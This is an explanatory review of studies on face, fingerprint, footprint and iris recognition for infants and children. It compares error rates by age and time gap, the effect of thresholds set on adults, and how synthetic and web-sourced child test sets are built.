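Hospitals want to avoid mixing up babies. *Iris Recognition for Infants* (Bhuiyan, Trokielewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 26% of the babies in one Boston intensive care unit were at risk of misidentification because their identifiers were similar. Twins and babies with common surnames are obvious examples.

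According to *Infant-ID* (Engelsma, Deb and colleagues, 2020), a vaccination clinic must answer two questions when a family arrives: has it seen this child before, and is this the child the parents say it is? In low-income countries 36% of people have no official identity document, and a newborn may not have a name yet. Food programmes face the same questions, with fraud as an added concern. Infants should get their first vaccines by the age of three months, so a clinic would have to enrol them in their first weeks and still recognise them months later. India's Aadhaar identity system covers more than 1.2 billion people but takes no biometric data from children under five.

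Searches for missing children may span decades. Deb and colleagues recount the case of Saroo Brierley, who got lost at an Indian railway station at the age of five and found his family again at 30. His mother recognised him from childhood pictures that his adoptive parents had kept.

### Above 90% in one sitting, below 50% at the next

In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers tested how well current software works on this age group. They took 630 photographs of 30 children, all under three when they joined, in seven sessions over about 24 months. Many sessions coincided with doctor's appointments at a local hospital. The photographer held the camera by hand, the youngest children sat on a parent's lap, and the team took pictures even when a child was crying. The researchers then compared the faces using four openly available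 networks: FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and CosFace.

The true accept rate (TAR) was above 90% at a false match rate of 0.1% when both photos came from the same session. When the reference photo came from the first session and the probe photo from a later one, the best overall TAR was 47.55%, which MagFace achieved on probe photos taken no more than four months after the first session.

Growth probably explains only a small part of that drop. If it were the main cause, TAR should have fallen much further over another four months, but MagFace's average for gaps of four to eight months was still 46.8%. Babies grow fastest at the start, so growth may have mattered more for the youngest, but the extra four months did not lower TAR among the two-year-olds.

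The more likely cause is the design of the first test. Photos taken seconds apart share the same light, head angle and expression, and Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers note that some of their photos were near-duplicates. A program that only compared pixels might match many of these pairs correctly. By the next visit, the light, angle and expression have all changed, so the network has to rely on features specific to the child's face.

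A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the system worked. Same-session testing is convenient because it needs only one visit, and most earlier work on infants' faces relied on it. But a useful test has to include the changes that will occur in use. A test for a vaccination programme needs photos taken months apart, while one for a maternity ward needs photos taken days apart, in different lighting and with the baby in different moods. The 2026 study doesn't establish whether the system would work in a maternity ward, because its shortest category of time between sessions covers everything up to four months.

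### Age and time gap in one grid

The next table shows MagFace's TAR at an FMR of 0.1%. Each column follows the children who were a given age at their first session.

| Time gap | 0–6 months | 6–12 months | 1–1.5 years | 1.5–2 years | 2–2.5 years | 2.5–3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 months | 30.7% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 51.7% | 58.4% | 64.7% |
| 4–8 months | 27.7% | 32.9% | 43.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
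| 8–12 months | 25.3% | 30.3% | 41.0% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 64.1% |
| 12–16 months | 20.7% | 25.4% | 34.6% | 44.1% | 52.3% | 58.1% |
| 16–20 months | 17.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 41.1% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| 20–24 months | 14.9% | 19.9% | 29.5% | 39.1% | 46.1% | 51.1% |

The overall figure of 47.55% is the average of the top row, with each age group counted equally regardless of how many children it contains. The other three networks show the same pattern at slightly lower levels. All these results are for the networks as released. A version of MagFace adapted to the children did better at the longest gaps.

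Across the top row, where the time gap is fixed, TAR more than doubles with age at enrolment, from 30.7% for children enrolled before six months to 64.7% for those enrolled at two and a half or later. Down each column, age at enrolment is fixed and the gap lengthens. TAR falls by half for the earliest-enrolled children, to 14.9%, and by about a fifth for the latest-enrolled, to 51.1%. So age at enrolment made a bigger difference here than nearly two years of growth, while among the schoolchildren growth made the bigger difference.

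Growth probably harms matching more than the columns show. The child also gets older further down each column, and older faces are easier to match, which should offset some of the loss.

Comparing children who were the same age in the probe photo avoids this, and it shows that a recent reference photo roughly doubles a one-year-old's chance of a match. Children enrolled at 12 to 18 months and photographed again within four months were 12 to 22 months old in the probe photo, and 43.3% of their photo pairs matched. Children enrolled before six months and photographed again 12 to 16 months later were in the same age range in the probe photo, but only 20.7% of their pairs matched. Their reference photos were a year older and showed much younger babies.

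The last column fits badly with the school results. The same laboratory, using the same network at the same FMR, matched 97.8% of pairs for children enrolled at three to five with gaps of up to two years. The small difference in age cannot explain a gap of 30 points or more. The school team worked under controlled conditions, whereas the toddlers squirmed in front of a hand-held camera, so the photographs probably account for much of the toddlers' shortfall. A stricter threshold may also contribute, if babies resemble one another more than older children do. These explanations don't help a clinic, because its photos would look more like the toddlers' than the schoolchildren's.

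Thirty children are enough to establish that TAR drops sharply between sessions. Even if each child counted as a single observation, the 95% interval around 47.55% would run from about 31% to 65%, far below 90%. The individual cells are less certain, because six age groups leave about five children per column. On the same cautious assumption, the intervals for 30.7% and 64.7% overlap widely. With so few children, one who is unusually hard to match should noticeably lower a column's TAR, yet TAR rises with every step in age, in every row and for all four networks. This regularity is surprising, and a larger study might well not reproduce it.

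The FMR is also uncertain. Thirty children make only 435 different pairs, and even if those pairs were independent and none produced a false match, they would support only the claim that the FMR is below about 0.7%.

The general direction of the age effect has some independent support. *Face recognition for newborns, toddlers, and pre-school children* (Siddiqui, Vatsa and Singh, 2018) reports searches with one reference photo per child. The right child came first in 62.7% of searches for newborns and 85.1% for toddlers, though the two groups came from separate databases.

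### The 2016 study and the age of three

Ten years earlier, a commercial matcher had performed similarly poorly on a much larger group of children. In *Automatic face recognition of newborns, infants, and toddlers*, Best-Rowden, Hoole and Jain (2016) tested it on 3,144 photos of 314 children aged up to four. Deb and colleagues give its true accept rate as 47.93% after six months, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Singh and Schuckers give 60.94% for the same dataset after one year. Accuracy should fall as the gap between photos grows, so the two figures probably reflect different subsets of the children or different scoring methods.

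The closeness of 47.93% and 47.55% doesn't show that face matching failed to improve for babies over the decade, because the 2016 children were up to a year older, the gap between photos was six months instead of at most four, and the mix of ages was different. Only running the old and new matchers on the same photos would settle the question. The first study had ten times as many children but followed them for a year at most, while the second followed its few children for two years.

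Best-Rowden and colleagues suggested that face recognition may be feasible for children enrolled at three or older. The school photographs support this for gaps of up to about four years, if the pictures are taken carefully. Recognition is less reliable without that care. Deb and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 106 children aged two to four in which TAR was 19% with a single reference photo per child. Age three may matter simply because a child can then be persuaded to sit still and look at a camera, and the face itself may change little at that age.

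### Fingerprints, footprints and irises

Fingerprints seem to be the most promising alternative. The ridge pattern is present at birth, but an ordinary reader, at 500 pixels per inch, is too coarse to capture it well because a baby's ridges are only four or five pixels apart, about half the adult spacing. Engelsma and colleagues built a 1,900-pixel-per-inch reader for $85, with a glass prism at the front so that the operator could reach the short fingers of a clenched fist. The software enlarges prints from the first three months by 10% to allow for growth. A single correction like this works fairly well because a fingerprint mostly gets bigger, whereas a face changes its proportions.

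They tested the system on 315 infants at a charitable hospital in Agra, India. After three months, at a false match rate of 0.1%, the true accept rate was 64.7% for babies enrolled in their first month, 63.9% for those enrolled in their second and 92.8% for those enrolled in their third. Among 73 babies enrolled in their third month and fingerprinted on both devices, the true accept rate was 52.1% with an ordinary reader and 93.2% with the new one.

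Twenty of the babies enrolled in their third month came to all four sessions. The fingerprint system accepted 19 of them (95%) after three months, 18 (90%) after nine and 17 (85%) after twelve. For children enrolled before six months of age, MagFace accepted 25.3% of face pairs after eight to twelve months. The gap is very large, even allowing for two advantages the fingerprint system had. It averaged several comparisons across both thumbs, while the face figures come from single photos, and it automatically rejected any pair of opposite sex.

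Engelsma and colleagues also found a milder form of the same-session mistake in their own field. An earlier fingerprint study of 142 infants had reported a TAR of 85% to 96%, but it pooled comparisons from all time gaps, so successful matches shortly after enrolment can hide failures months later.

Footprinting has been used the longest but has the weakest record. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers report that more than 90% of US hospitals take footprints from newborns, but they cite two old studies that found the prints were of little use. In one, trained experts could identify only 10 of 51 babies. In the other, none of 1,917 prints from Brazilian hospitals were detailed enough to use. High-resolution sensors have since raised accuracy to 67.7% for feet and 83% for palms, but staff must first remove socks and clean the foot, or prise open the hand.

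Iris recognition is attractive because the iris's pattern may last for life. The photographer Steve McCurry took a famous portrait of Sharbat Gula in a refugee camp in 1984, when she was 12, and the computer scientist John Daugman confirmed her identity 18 years later by comparing the irises in the old and new photographs. The evidence for babies is much thinner. Bhuiyan and colleagues photographed the eyes of 17 infants aged four to six weeks with a purpose-built sensor. A leading commercial matcher could not process any of the images, partly because the babies' pupils appeared brighter than their irises under infrared light, the reverse of most adult images. The team retrained the software that locates the iris, using adult images with artificially brightened pupils, and reduced the equal error rate to 3%.

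That 3% comes from a test in which all the images of each baby were taken during one visit, in bursts of ten seconds, so the test included near-duplicates and could not show the effect of growth. The conditions were also very different from those of a village clinic, because the babies were having a routine eye examination, with drops to widen the pupils, a local anaesthetic and a device to hold the eyelids open. Bhuiyan and colleagues call the stability of the iris pattern in the first weeks and months one of the most crucial open questions. Torrey Hutchison's thesis, *A Longitudinal Analysis on the Feasibility of Iris Recognition Performance for Infants*, followed children from birth to two and found that iris matching worked worst in the first six months.

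## Children's passport-style photos judged by a threshold set for adults

*The Impact of Age-Related Variables on Facial Comparisons with Images of Children* (Michalski, 2017) is one of the largest studies of children's faces. It tests what happens when an agency sets a threshold on adults and then applies it to children. The study needed no volunteers because an Australian government agency already held millions of suitable photos. These follow passport standards, with a front view and a neutral expression, so they avoid most of the squirming and blur seen in the toddler studies.

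### Millions of photos and five commercial algorithms

3M, Aware, Cognitec, Morpho and NEC supplied the algorithms, which Michalski labels A to E without saying which company supplied which. Each genuine pair is a photo of a child aged 0 to 17 and a photo of the same person taken up to ten years later. Michalski also compared the earlier photo with photos of 30 other people, all of the same sex and age as the person in the later photo. The thesis's counts add up to about 2.3 million genuine pairs, almost 60% of which span four or five years, presumably because Australian children's passports are valid for five years.

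Sources disagree about the size of the study. Michalski's thesis gives 4,652,868 images, *Identity Document to Selfie Face Matching Across Adolescence* (2019) gives 4,562,868, and Bahmani and Schuckers write of more than three million. The first two numbers differ only in the order of two digits, so one is almost certainly a slip. The thesis is the better source because it is the original record. A companion test in the same thesis used a similar number of images of children, 4,628,323, along with 6,363,154 of adults.

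In that companion test, Michalski set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% on adults, then used the same threshold for children.

| Algorithm | Adults' FNMR | Children's FMR | Children's FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.6% | 0.1% | 42.9% |
| B | 30.6% | 0.5% | 57.4% |
| C | 11.4% | 0.3% | 42.4% |
| D | 10.5% | 0.6% | 34.0% |
| E | 2.1% | 0.2% | 23.5% |

Algorithm E was the most accurate on both groups, but its false non-match rate (FNMR) was eleven times as high for children as for adults. The comparison favored the children, because the two photos in their genuine pairs were taken an average of 5.6 years apart, compared with 7.0 years for adults. All five algorithms date from 2017 or earlier, so a buyer today should expect much lower error rates.

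The false match rates (FMRs) in this table are averages over all children, which hide large differences between them. On these averages, false matches look like the smaller problem. Algorithm A's FMR appears unchanged, although averaging its more detailed results, weighted by the number of pairs, gives about 0.2%.

### False matches and false rejections by age and time gap

The next table shows algorithm C's error rates at the same adult threshold. Each cell gives the FMR, then the FNMR, both in percent.

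| Age in earlier photo | Gap under 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 6.03 / 44.5 | 3.04 / 55.3 | 1.04 / 68.5 | 0.59 / 74.3 | 0.05 / 93.1 |
| 2 | 4.24 / 17.0 | 3.21 / 19.3 | 2.64 / 32.3 | 1.21 / 39.4 | 0.10 / 74.7 |
| 4 | 3.26 / 13.9 | 3.13 / 20.2 | 1.68 / 27.4 | 0.89 / 33.5 | 0.04 / 76.4 |
| 6 | 2.39 / 16.4 | 1.85 / 16.2 | 1.06 / 23.7 | 0.58 / 30.5 | 0.02 / 73.7 |
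| 8 | 1.82 / 10.2 | 1.39 / 11.7 | 0.70 / 22.8 | 0.27 / 32.7 | 0.02 / 67.6 |
| 10 | 0.91 / 12.3 | 0.73 / 11.5 | 0.29 / 26.0 | 0.11 / 35.6 | 0.02 / 61.5 |
| 13 | 0.16 / 11.3 | 0.19 / 12.3 | 0.10 / 24.1 | 0.06 / 29.6 | 0.03 / 51.6 |
| 16 | 0.14 / 10.6 | 0.09 / 11.4 | 0.09 / 18.0 | 0.06 / 22.6 | 0.03 / 38.1 |

False matches are most common at the top left, where both photos show very young children of nearly the same age. False rejections are most common at the top right, where a young child has had ten years to grow. FMR falls along each row as the age gap widens, because an impostor pair with a ten-year gap might combine a four-year-old with a different child aged fourteen, and their faces have little in common.

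The other algorithms follow the same pattern. With algorithm E, FMR was 11.64% for babies and 0.01% when the second photo showed a child ten years older. At that gap, the algorithm rejected 95.1% of the babies' genuine pairs. The long gaps also involve older cameras and scanners, so growth does not explain the whole rise in FNMR.

Michalski, Yiu and Malec published a related paper in 2018 on a single NEC product, NeoFace 3.1. According to Bahmani and Schuckers, it gave these results at a three-year gap, again with a threshold set for an FMR of 0.1% on adults:

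| Age | FMR | True accept rate (TAR) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 95.2% |

So the FMR for four-year-olds was thirteen times the rate the threshold was meant to guarantee. The text of the thesis does not contain these figures, but its other results make them credible. At the same ages and gap, FMR fell from 0.92% to 0.59% for algorithm A and from 4.31% to 3.01% for algorithm D. None of algorithms A to D had a TAR above 86.1% at these ages, so NeoFace was probably algorithm E, if the thesis and the paper used the same version.

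The high TARs are also less reassuring because they are partly the result of a lenient threshold. When Michalski tightened algorithm E's threshold until FMR was 0.1% at each age, TAR fell to 77.6% at age four, 83.7% at five and 88.2% at six.

### Why different children get high scores

Children's faces vary less than adults', and a network trained on adults may have learned little about telling children apart. The embeddings of children's faces may therefore share a component that represents "young child".

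A simple model shows what such a component would do to the scores. Treat each child's embedding as an arrow of length 1:

e = a · c + √(1 − a²) · u

Here c is a direction that all children of one age share, u is the child's individual direction, at right angles to c, and a is the strength of the shared part. The cosine similarity of two different children is then

e₁ · e₂ = a² + (1 − a²)(u₁ · u₂)

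If the individual directions are unrelated, the last term averages zero and the mean impostor score is a². A shared part of 0.4 raises it from 0 to 0.16. The model also reproduces the pattern along the rows of the table. Fourteen-year-olds have a different shared direction from four-year-olds, so the extra similarity between strangers fades. A genuine pair loses this similarity too, and growth may also change the individual part.

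*Child Face Recognition at Scale* (2023) used computer-generated faces and measured a mean impostor score of 0.09 for adults of both sexes, compared with 0.17 for girls and 0.24 for boys aged one to four. The young children's impostor scores also varied more, while the mean for genuine pairs stayed at about 0.90. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1% for men would falsely match about 14% of pairs of the youngest boys. That is a rough estimate, because the software that generated the faces may have made small children look too much alike.

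Both anatomy and training data can raise the similarity scores between photos of different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on its current tests, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, but adds that a group's scores can shift when developers train on too few of its faces. The 2019 report by Grother and colleagues has evidence that training data matters. Many algorithms gave high false match rates on East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China gave low ones, a difference that anatomy alone cannot explain. If the same holds for children, training on more of their faces should reduce the problem, though probably not eliminate it.

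### A search among 10,000 other children

When a system searches a collection by comparing a probe photo with N photos of other people, the expected number of false matches is N times the false match rate (FMR). Among 10,000 other children, an FMR of 0.1% gives 10 false matches and an FMR of 1.3% gives 130.

Suppose police search for a seven-year-old whose reference photo shows her at four. Based on the NeoFace figures, she would score above the threshold 91.8% of the time, but someone would have to pick her out from about 130 other candidates. If NeoFace is algorithm E, raising the threshold until only 10 others remained would cut her chance of appearing to 77.6%. The real number of false candidates depends on the ages of the people in the collection. Photos of other seven-year-olds would produce more, and photos of teenagers far fewer.

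Some search software does more than run N separate comparisons, so the multiplication does not always hold. Grother and colleagues found no detectable differences in false matches between groups for a few highly accurate search algorithms. An agency with such an algorithm might avoid the problem, but it would have to test it on children to know.

### False matches by age in NIST's tests

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. False matches were especially common among the youngest children and the oldest adults. *Image conditions for machine based face recognition of juvenile faces* (2019) reports that an earlier NIST test found that false identifications fell steadily as children got older.

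These rates depend heavily on who the impostors are. An annex to the 2019 report, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes a test of 195 billion comparisons between high-quality portraits. The test used one threshold throughout, but the impostor pairs ranged from random strangers to people of the same sex, age group and country.

With two sexes, five age groups and 24 countries of equal size, only one random pair in 2 × 5 × 24 = 240 shares all three. The other 239 pairs are mostly easy to tell apart, so they lower the overall FMR. If every false match came from the pairs that share all three, the FMR for those pairs would be 240 times the overall rate. The hundredfold increase in the Homeland Security study cited earlier is therefore quite possible.

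Michalski had already matched impostors by sex and age for both adults and children. An agency that set its threshold on random adult pairs would get a more lenient threshold and even more false matches among children.

NIST now pairs impostors by sex, age group and region of birth in its regular tables, last updated in March 2025. But the only age comparison with its own column is between people over 65 and those aged 20 to 35, and the false non-match table breaks results down only by region of birth. Buyers therefore can't tell from these tables how an algorithm performs on six-year-olds.

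Photographs taken outside controlled settings are even harder to match. Michalski reports that in a NIST test on images of children related to exploitation cases, the false non-match rate ranged from 47% to 100% at a false match rate of 0.01%.

### Apple's warning about children under 13

Apple's warning about Face ID and children under 13 also covers twins and siblings who look alike. *About Face ID advanced technology* says the risk of a false match is even higher for all these groups when Face ID is used with a mask, but gives no rate for them. Apple's one-in-a-million figure is for a random person trying to unlock the phone. A brother, sister or classmate is most likely to pick up a ten-year-old's phone, so the published rate doesn't measure the risk from the people most likely to try unlocking it.

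According to The Guardian's *Apple* (2017), the company's security guide for the iPhone X recommended that children under 13 not use Face ID. Apple's current guide recommends a passcode to anyone concerned about a false match. Manufacturers rarely state an age limit like this publicly. iPhone users can simply use a passcode instead, but a border agency has no equally simple substitute for face matching.

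### Separate thresholds for children

An agency that knows a child's date of birth can choose a threshold suited to the child's age. Michalski found that one agency interviewed for the thesis already used different thresholds for children and adults, while another did not.

The diagram shows the effect for algorithm C on children photographed at age four and again three years later. The stricter threshold lowers their false match rate (FMR) to 0.1%.

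```
                   adult             stricter
                 threshold           threshold
lower scores         |                   |        higher scores
---------------------+-------------------+---------------------
Impostor pairs       |                   |
            98.32%   |       1.58%       |   0.10%
Genuine pairs        |                   |
            27.4%    |       19.3%       |   53.3%
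```

Moving to the stricter threshold changes the result only for pairs that score between the two thresholds. It rejects another 1.58% of impostor pairs, but also another 19.3% of genuine pairs, which raises the FNMR from 27.4% to 46.7%.

A threshold chosen for each age and gap is sometimes lower than the adult one. For four-year-olds with a ten-year gap, algorithm C's FMR at the adult threshold was only 0.04%, so Michalski could lower the threshold and still keep FMR at 0.1%. This cut FNMR only from 76.4% to 72.2%. Age-specific thresholds can correct excess false matches, but they do little to reduce false non-matches for children whose faces have changed.

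Algorithm E shows how much accuracy remained when Michalski fixed FMR at 0.1% in every cell:

| Age in earlier photo | FNMR at 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 75.2% | 78.2% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 39.2% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 28.0% | 41.5% |
| 6 | 9.8% | 11.8% | 15.4% | 21.1% | 31.7% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 17.4% | 21.1% |
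| 10 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 15.7% |
| 12 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| 14 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

By age 16, the algorithm did about as well as it did on adults, whose false non-match rate (FNMR) was 2.1% with an average of seven years between photos. For babies it was nearly useless, however short the gap. A single "child" threshold would therefore be too lenient for some children and too strict for others. Separate thresholds for narrower age bands would work better, but setting each one requires a large set of impostor pairs from that band.

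### Who gains and who loses

The security case for separate thresholds is that children deserve the protection of an agency's promised false match rate as much as adults do. A lenient threshold makes it easier for a trafficker to take a child across a border on another child's passport. The trafficker can also choose a passport whose photo resembles the child, so the real risk is higher than in a test with randomly chosen impostors.

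The argument against the stricter threshold is that it turns away many more honest travellers, and nearly all travellers are honest. Michalski cites an estimate that one passport application in 400 involves identity fraud. At that rate, 100,000 of the four-year-olds in the diagram would include 250 impostors. The stricter threshold would stop about four more of them and reject about 19,000 more genuine children, or nearly 5,000 for each extra impostor stopped.

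That many extra rejections per impostor stopped seems less absurd when compared with what agencies already accept for adults. On the same assumptions, tightening algorithm C's adult threshold from an FMR of 1% to 0.1% causes about 2,500 extra rejections per impostor stopped. An agency that insists on 0.1% for adults therefore needs a reason to refuse roughly twice that ratio for children. One possible reason is what happens to families after a rejection. The stricter threshold is easy to defend if they wait briefly for an officer, but much harder to defend if they miss their flight.

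Fairness alone cannot determine the threshold, because no threshold gives the four-year-olds the same two error rates as adults. Algorithm C rejected 11.4% of genuine adult pairs. Matching that figure for the four-year-olds would require a threshold even more lenient than the adult one, which would raise their FMR above 1.68%. Using one threshold for everybody leaves these children both easier to impersonate and more likely to be wrongly rejected than adults.

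Grother and colleagues point out that a second attempt can usually correct a false rejection at a gate. This works when the cause is a blink or a bad angle, but a child who has outgrown the reference photo will probably fail again because the second attempt uses the same photo. Children therefore need another way through, such as an officer who checks the document.

In a search for a missing child, however, a missed match may do more harm than a false one, because it could mean that nobody finds the child, whereas a false candidate takes a reviewer some time to check. The police might then reasonably choose a more lenient threshold than the adult one, provided they have enough staff to examine the candidates. They may also not know an unidentified child's age, and without it they cannot look up the right threshold.

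## Child celebrities and computer-generated children as test sets

Michalski had access to government photographs that almost no other researcher can see. Others testing face recognition on large numbers of children have mostly collected pictures from the web or generated them by computer. Both methods make it hard to tell whether errors come from youth, growth or the pictures.

### Eight systems and 745 child celebrities

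*Face Recognition Algorithm Bias* (Srinivas, Ricanek and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial systems, two government systems and one open-source system on 7,990 photos of 745 American child actors. The average age in the photos was 12.8. For comparison, it used 9,164 photos of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of web photos, almost all of adults.

All eight systems did worse on the children. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the best had a true accept rate (TAR) of 75.9% and the worst 43.4%. These figures are now out of date, but they were a large advance at the time. In *A review of face recognition against longitudinal child faces* (2015), the best of six methods had a TAR of only 37% on an earlier, smaller version of the child set, at the more lenient FMR of 1%. The best system in 2019 reached 87.1% at that FMR.

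These systems were less accurate on one collection of child photos than on one collection of adult photos, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the children's age.

The choice of reference photos makes wrong rejections hard to explain. Srinivas and colleagues enrolled each child's youngest photo and used the rest as probe photos. They included only children with photos at three or more different ages, so many pairs of photos of the same child were taken a year or more apart. The youngest photo is also the least like an adult face. A wrong rejection could therefore come from youth, growth or both, and the published rates can't separate these causes because they pool all ages and time gaps.

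The adult photos had no age labels, so the team enrolled each person's first photo by file name. The adults had also aged between photos. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average age difference of 4.94 years for the genuine pairs in LFW's standard test. But without a label on each photo, nobody could pick out adult pairs with the same age gaps as the children's.

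The pictures also differ. According to Idiap's *The Labeled Faces in the Wild Database* (2015), LFW includes only faces detected by the Viola-Jones detector, an early face-finding program, which probably favoured clear frontal views. LFW had also been available since 2007, and Srinivas and colleagues concede that developers may have trained their systems on it. That would have raised the adult results for a reason unrelated to age.

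Accuracy can differ greatly between collections of children's faces. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five emotion-recognition models on children and found accuracies of 66% to 96% on posed studio portraits, but 49% to 64% on a more varied set. Emotion recognition is a different task, but it also depends on pose and expression.

An unlucky choice of collections can even reverse the result, making children seem easier to recognise than adults. Bahmani and Schuckers ran MagFace on AgeDB, a set of uncontrolled photos, nearly all of adults, with gaps of up to 90 years. At an FMR of 0.01%, MagFace's TAR was 40.2% on AgeDB, compared with 93.3% for the Clarkson schoolchildren.

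Comparing children and adults within one collection is safer. In AgeDB, MagFace's similarity scores for pairs of photos of the same person fell by 0.022 a year for the children and 0.004 a year for the adults. The set has only 109 children under 16, and a person's childhood photos tend to come from older cameras, but the fivefold difference is at least in the same direction as the school results.

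### One invented person at six ages

A computer can generate the same invented person as an adult and as a child, with the same camera and lighting. *Child Face Recognition at Scale* describes one such dataset, HDA-SynChildFaces, which has 188,328 images of 1,652 invented people. The Darmstadt research group da/sec has offered it to researchers since 2024 but forbids commercial use.

The pictures come from StyleGAN3, a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic face. The team built the dataset in five steps:

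1. It generated random faces and discarded those that looked too young or had poor image quality.
2. It altered some of the codes to balance six racial groups, because a classifier had labelled 70% of the original faces white and only 0.5% black.
3. It moved each adult's code in a "younger" direction to make five child versions, from ages 13–16 down to 1–4.
4. It removed faces whose codes had moved too far from the normal range and no longer looked human.
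5. It made 18 variations of each picture by changing the pose, expression, lighting or file compression.

To find the "younger" direction, the team generated 500,000 faces, had software estimate their ages, and kept the top and bottom tenths. It then fitted a flat boundary between the old and young codes. If n is the direction at right angles to that boundary, the edited code is

w′ = w + α · n

where w is the adult's code and α sets how far to move and which way.

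The team tested three matchers. The table reports the false non-match rate (FNMR), with a separate threshold for each age band to keep the false match rate (FMR) at 0.1%.

| Age band | MagFace FNMR | ArcFace FNMR | Commercial FNMR | MagFace mean impostor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and over | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.08 |
| 13–16 | 0.71% | 0.75% | 0.65% | 0.12 |
| 10–13 | 0.90% | 1.01% | 0.83% | 0.13 |
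| 7–10 | 1.00% | 1.39% | 1.04% | 0.14 |
| 4–7 | 1.30% | 1.88% | 1.40% | 0.15 |
| 1–4 | 2.49% | 3.45% | 1.78% | 0.20 |

MagFace's genuine scores barely changed with age, so FNMR rose because higher impostor scores pushed up the threshold.

MagFace's FNMR was higher for women (0.31%) than for men (0.03%), but among the youngest children it was higher for boys (3.22%) than for girls (2.39%). Among children aged one to four, the rate ranged from 2.16% for the Latino-Hispanic group to 6.31% for the Asian group. Among adults, the Black group had the highest rate, at 0.86%, while the white and Latino-Hispanic groups had 0.02%.

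### How the generator can supply the answer

Each genuine pair in HDA-SynChildFaces stays within one age band and matches a picture with an altered copy of itself, so the test measures how well algorithms recognize young faces but not how well they handle growth. It also resembles the same-session tests that made face recognition look so good on babies, which probably explains why the error rates are so low. Michalski's best algorithm, also at a false match rate of 0.1%, wrongly rejected 19.5% of real four-year-olds after one year.

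The rise in impostor scores could come from the matchers or from the generator. For two invented people, the difference between their child codes is

w₁′ − w₂′ = (w₁ − w₂) + (α₁ − α₂) · n

Apart from movement along the age direction, the two children's codes differ exactly as much as the two adults' codes did. If the children's faces still score as more alike, either StyleGAN3 draws young faces with less variety or the matchers are worse at telling them apart. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. *Child Face Recognition at Scale* acknowledges that the generator was probably trained on too few examples of some groups, such as young Asian children, and so draws them too much alike. The high error rate for that group may therefore be due more to StyleGAN3 than to the matchers.

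Pairing an invented adult with the same invented person as a child would add a time gap, but it would also make the circularity worse. Every face in the dataset ages along the same straight line, whereas real children differ in when and how their jaws and noses grow. There is also no fact about what an invented woman looked like at four, so the generator's designers have to decide which child counts as her. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) limits its edits to a range of ages over which identity is preserved. If a face matcher is used to set the limits of that range, the test leaves out the changes that matchers handle worst.

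Synthetic test sets can still be useful for choosing between matchers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared 12 of them with seven real benchmarks, using 24 networks. The best two, MorphFace and Vec2Face, gave network rankings similar to those from the real sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two sets designed specifically for benchmarking came last, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.52, so a synthetic set needs checking before use.

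Even the two best synthetic benchmarks estimated actual error rates poorly. At an FMR of 0.1%, their FNMR differed from that of the real benchmarks by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points. None of the seven real benchmarks was a child set, and HDA-SynChildFaces was not among the 12 synthetic ones. Its makers did not check it against real children either, because they could find no suitable public photographs.

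### A standard test with real children

*Young Labeled Faces in the Wild (YLFW)* (Medvedev, Shadmand and Gonçalves, 2024) presents a benchmark meant to give researchers a common test, with 9,810 web photos of 3,069 children arranged into 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs. A separate development set has about 75,000 photos of 2,000 children for training and 1,887 photos of 1,016 other children for testing.

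| Network | FNMR on LFW | FNMR on the child benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 0.23% | 5.06% |
| MagFace | 0.23% | 6.59% |
| ArcFace | 0.23% | 7.26% |
| GhostFaceNet | 0.36% | 9.06% |

*At an FMR of 1%.*

The table shows that a near-perfect LFW result does not predict good performance on children, although picture quality and selection may again explain part of the difference. Unlike the children in the 2019 comparison, those in this benchmark are not celebrities, so they are less likely to appear in the networks' training data.

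Its treatment of age is looser. The team searched the web with keywords for age and race, then judged ages by eye and sorted the children into five broad groups, of which toddlers were the largest. They did not control the time gap between photos. They also grouped each child's search results by similarity and kept only the main cluster. If a face network did that grouping, it could have excluded photos of children whose faces had changed a lot.

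Three thousand impostor pairs are also too few to test strict thresholds, since an FMR of 0.1% would rest on three false matches. Of these pairs, 1,800 combine children of different races, who are easy to tell apart. At the threshold where ArcFace's two error rates were equal overall, its FMR was 6.5% for pairs of the same race and 0.55% for pairs of different races. The overall rate of 3% would therefore understate the risk of false matches in a school where most pupils share an ethnic background.

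Five student volunteers did worse than ArcFace on the same pairs. They accepted 82% of genuine pairs and 7.6% of impostor pairs, compared with 97% and 3% for ArcFace. They saw only tightly cropped faces of children they didn't know.

No newer benchmark of real children appears to have replaced this one. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers tests for facial hair, how much of the face is visible, and twins, but none for children, although two of the team had worked on the child celebrity study. Hossain and Schuckers still tested on the Clarkson schoolchildren.

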